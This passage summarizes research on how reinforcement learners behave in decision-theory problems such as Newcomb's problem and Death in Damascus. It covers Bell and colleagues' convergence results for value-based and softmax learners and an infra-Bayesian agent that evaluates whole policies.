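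In their version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the program's policy and fills the opaque box with probability *q*, the probability that the program one-boxes. One-boxing then yields 10*q* on average, and two-boxing yields 10*q* + 5. If the program one-boxes 80 percent of the time, its estimates of these averages approach 8 and 13, so it starts to two-box more. When it one-boxes only 20 percent of the time, they approach 2 and 7. Both actions now yield less, but two-boxing still yields 5 more than one-boxing. If the program's policy settles while it continues to explore, it settles on two-boxing and gets 5 each time, although a program that always one-boxed would get 10.

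The result is different if the predictor forecasts each act with a fixed accuracy. At 90 percent accuracy, one-boxing yields an average reward of 9 and two-boxing yields 5 + 1 = 6, so the program learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, because the average reward for each action no longer depends on the policy. They think their own version is more realistic for AI systems, which can choose at random so that even a predictor who knows the probabilities cannot foresee the individual act.

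They prove that a value-based program can converge only to a ratifiable policy, provided that its estimates become accurate and that in the long run it almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. Every action it still takes must be the best one given its policy, because otherwise its estimates would eventually favor a better action and it would switch. A program that stops exploring need only meet a weaker condition, which one-boxing satisfies. It could one-box forever because its estimates never come to reflect the 15 that two-boxing would bring.

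Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy cause only small changes in the environment's response, but the program may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that always gives nearly all the probability to the action with the highest estimate can't choose that way, so it never converges.

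A *softmax* program does better, because it gives actions with similar estimates similar probabilities. In one experiment, meeting Death in Aleppo brought a reward of 5, meeting him in Damascus brought 0, and escaping him brought 10. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times in three. Softmax programs reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each a third of the time. A program close to that policy learns to move away from it, and they prove that a softmax program almost certainly never settles on it. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where a loss takes away ten times the reward that a win brings, their programs also kept switching between actions, though the researchers couldn't prove that this goes on forever.

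These failures come from keeping a separate estimate for each action. According to Bell and colleagues, learners in earlier work usually assigned values to whole policies, and such a learner ends up with the policy that has the highest expected value in EDT's sense.

The agent that Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also evaluates policies. It can consider several models of its environment without assigning a probability to each, and it rates a policy by its expected reward under the worst of them. The same caution would keep a CDT agent from buying a box, but in this agent's model the prediction depends on its policy. With 1 dollar in the clear box and 10 in the opaque one, it one-boxes if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, which is also Lewis's threshold for these prizes. It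 also chose the best policy in Death in Damascus.

Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the right reason, unlike an EDT agent. Their experiment can't establish this, because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, and they acknowledge that it had nothing to learn. Considering the worst case made no difference, since the agent was certain about its environment. The agent did learn in another experiment, where it chose between two slot machines and the better one might occasionally cause a huge loss. But those machines didn't respond to its policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether such an agent could discover a predictor from its rewards alone.
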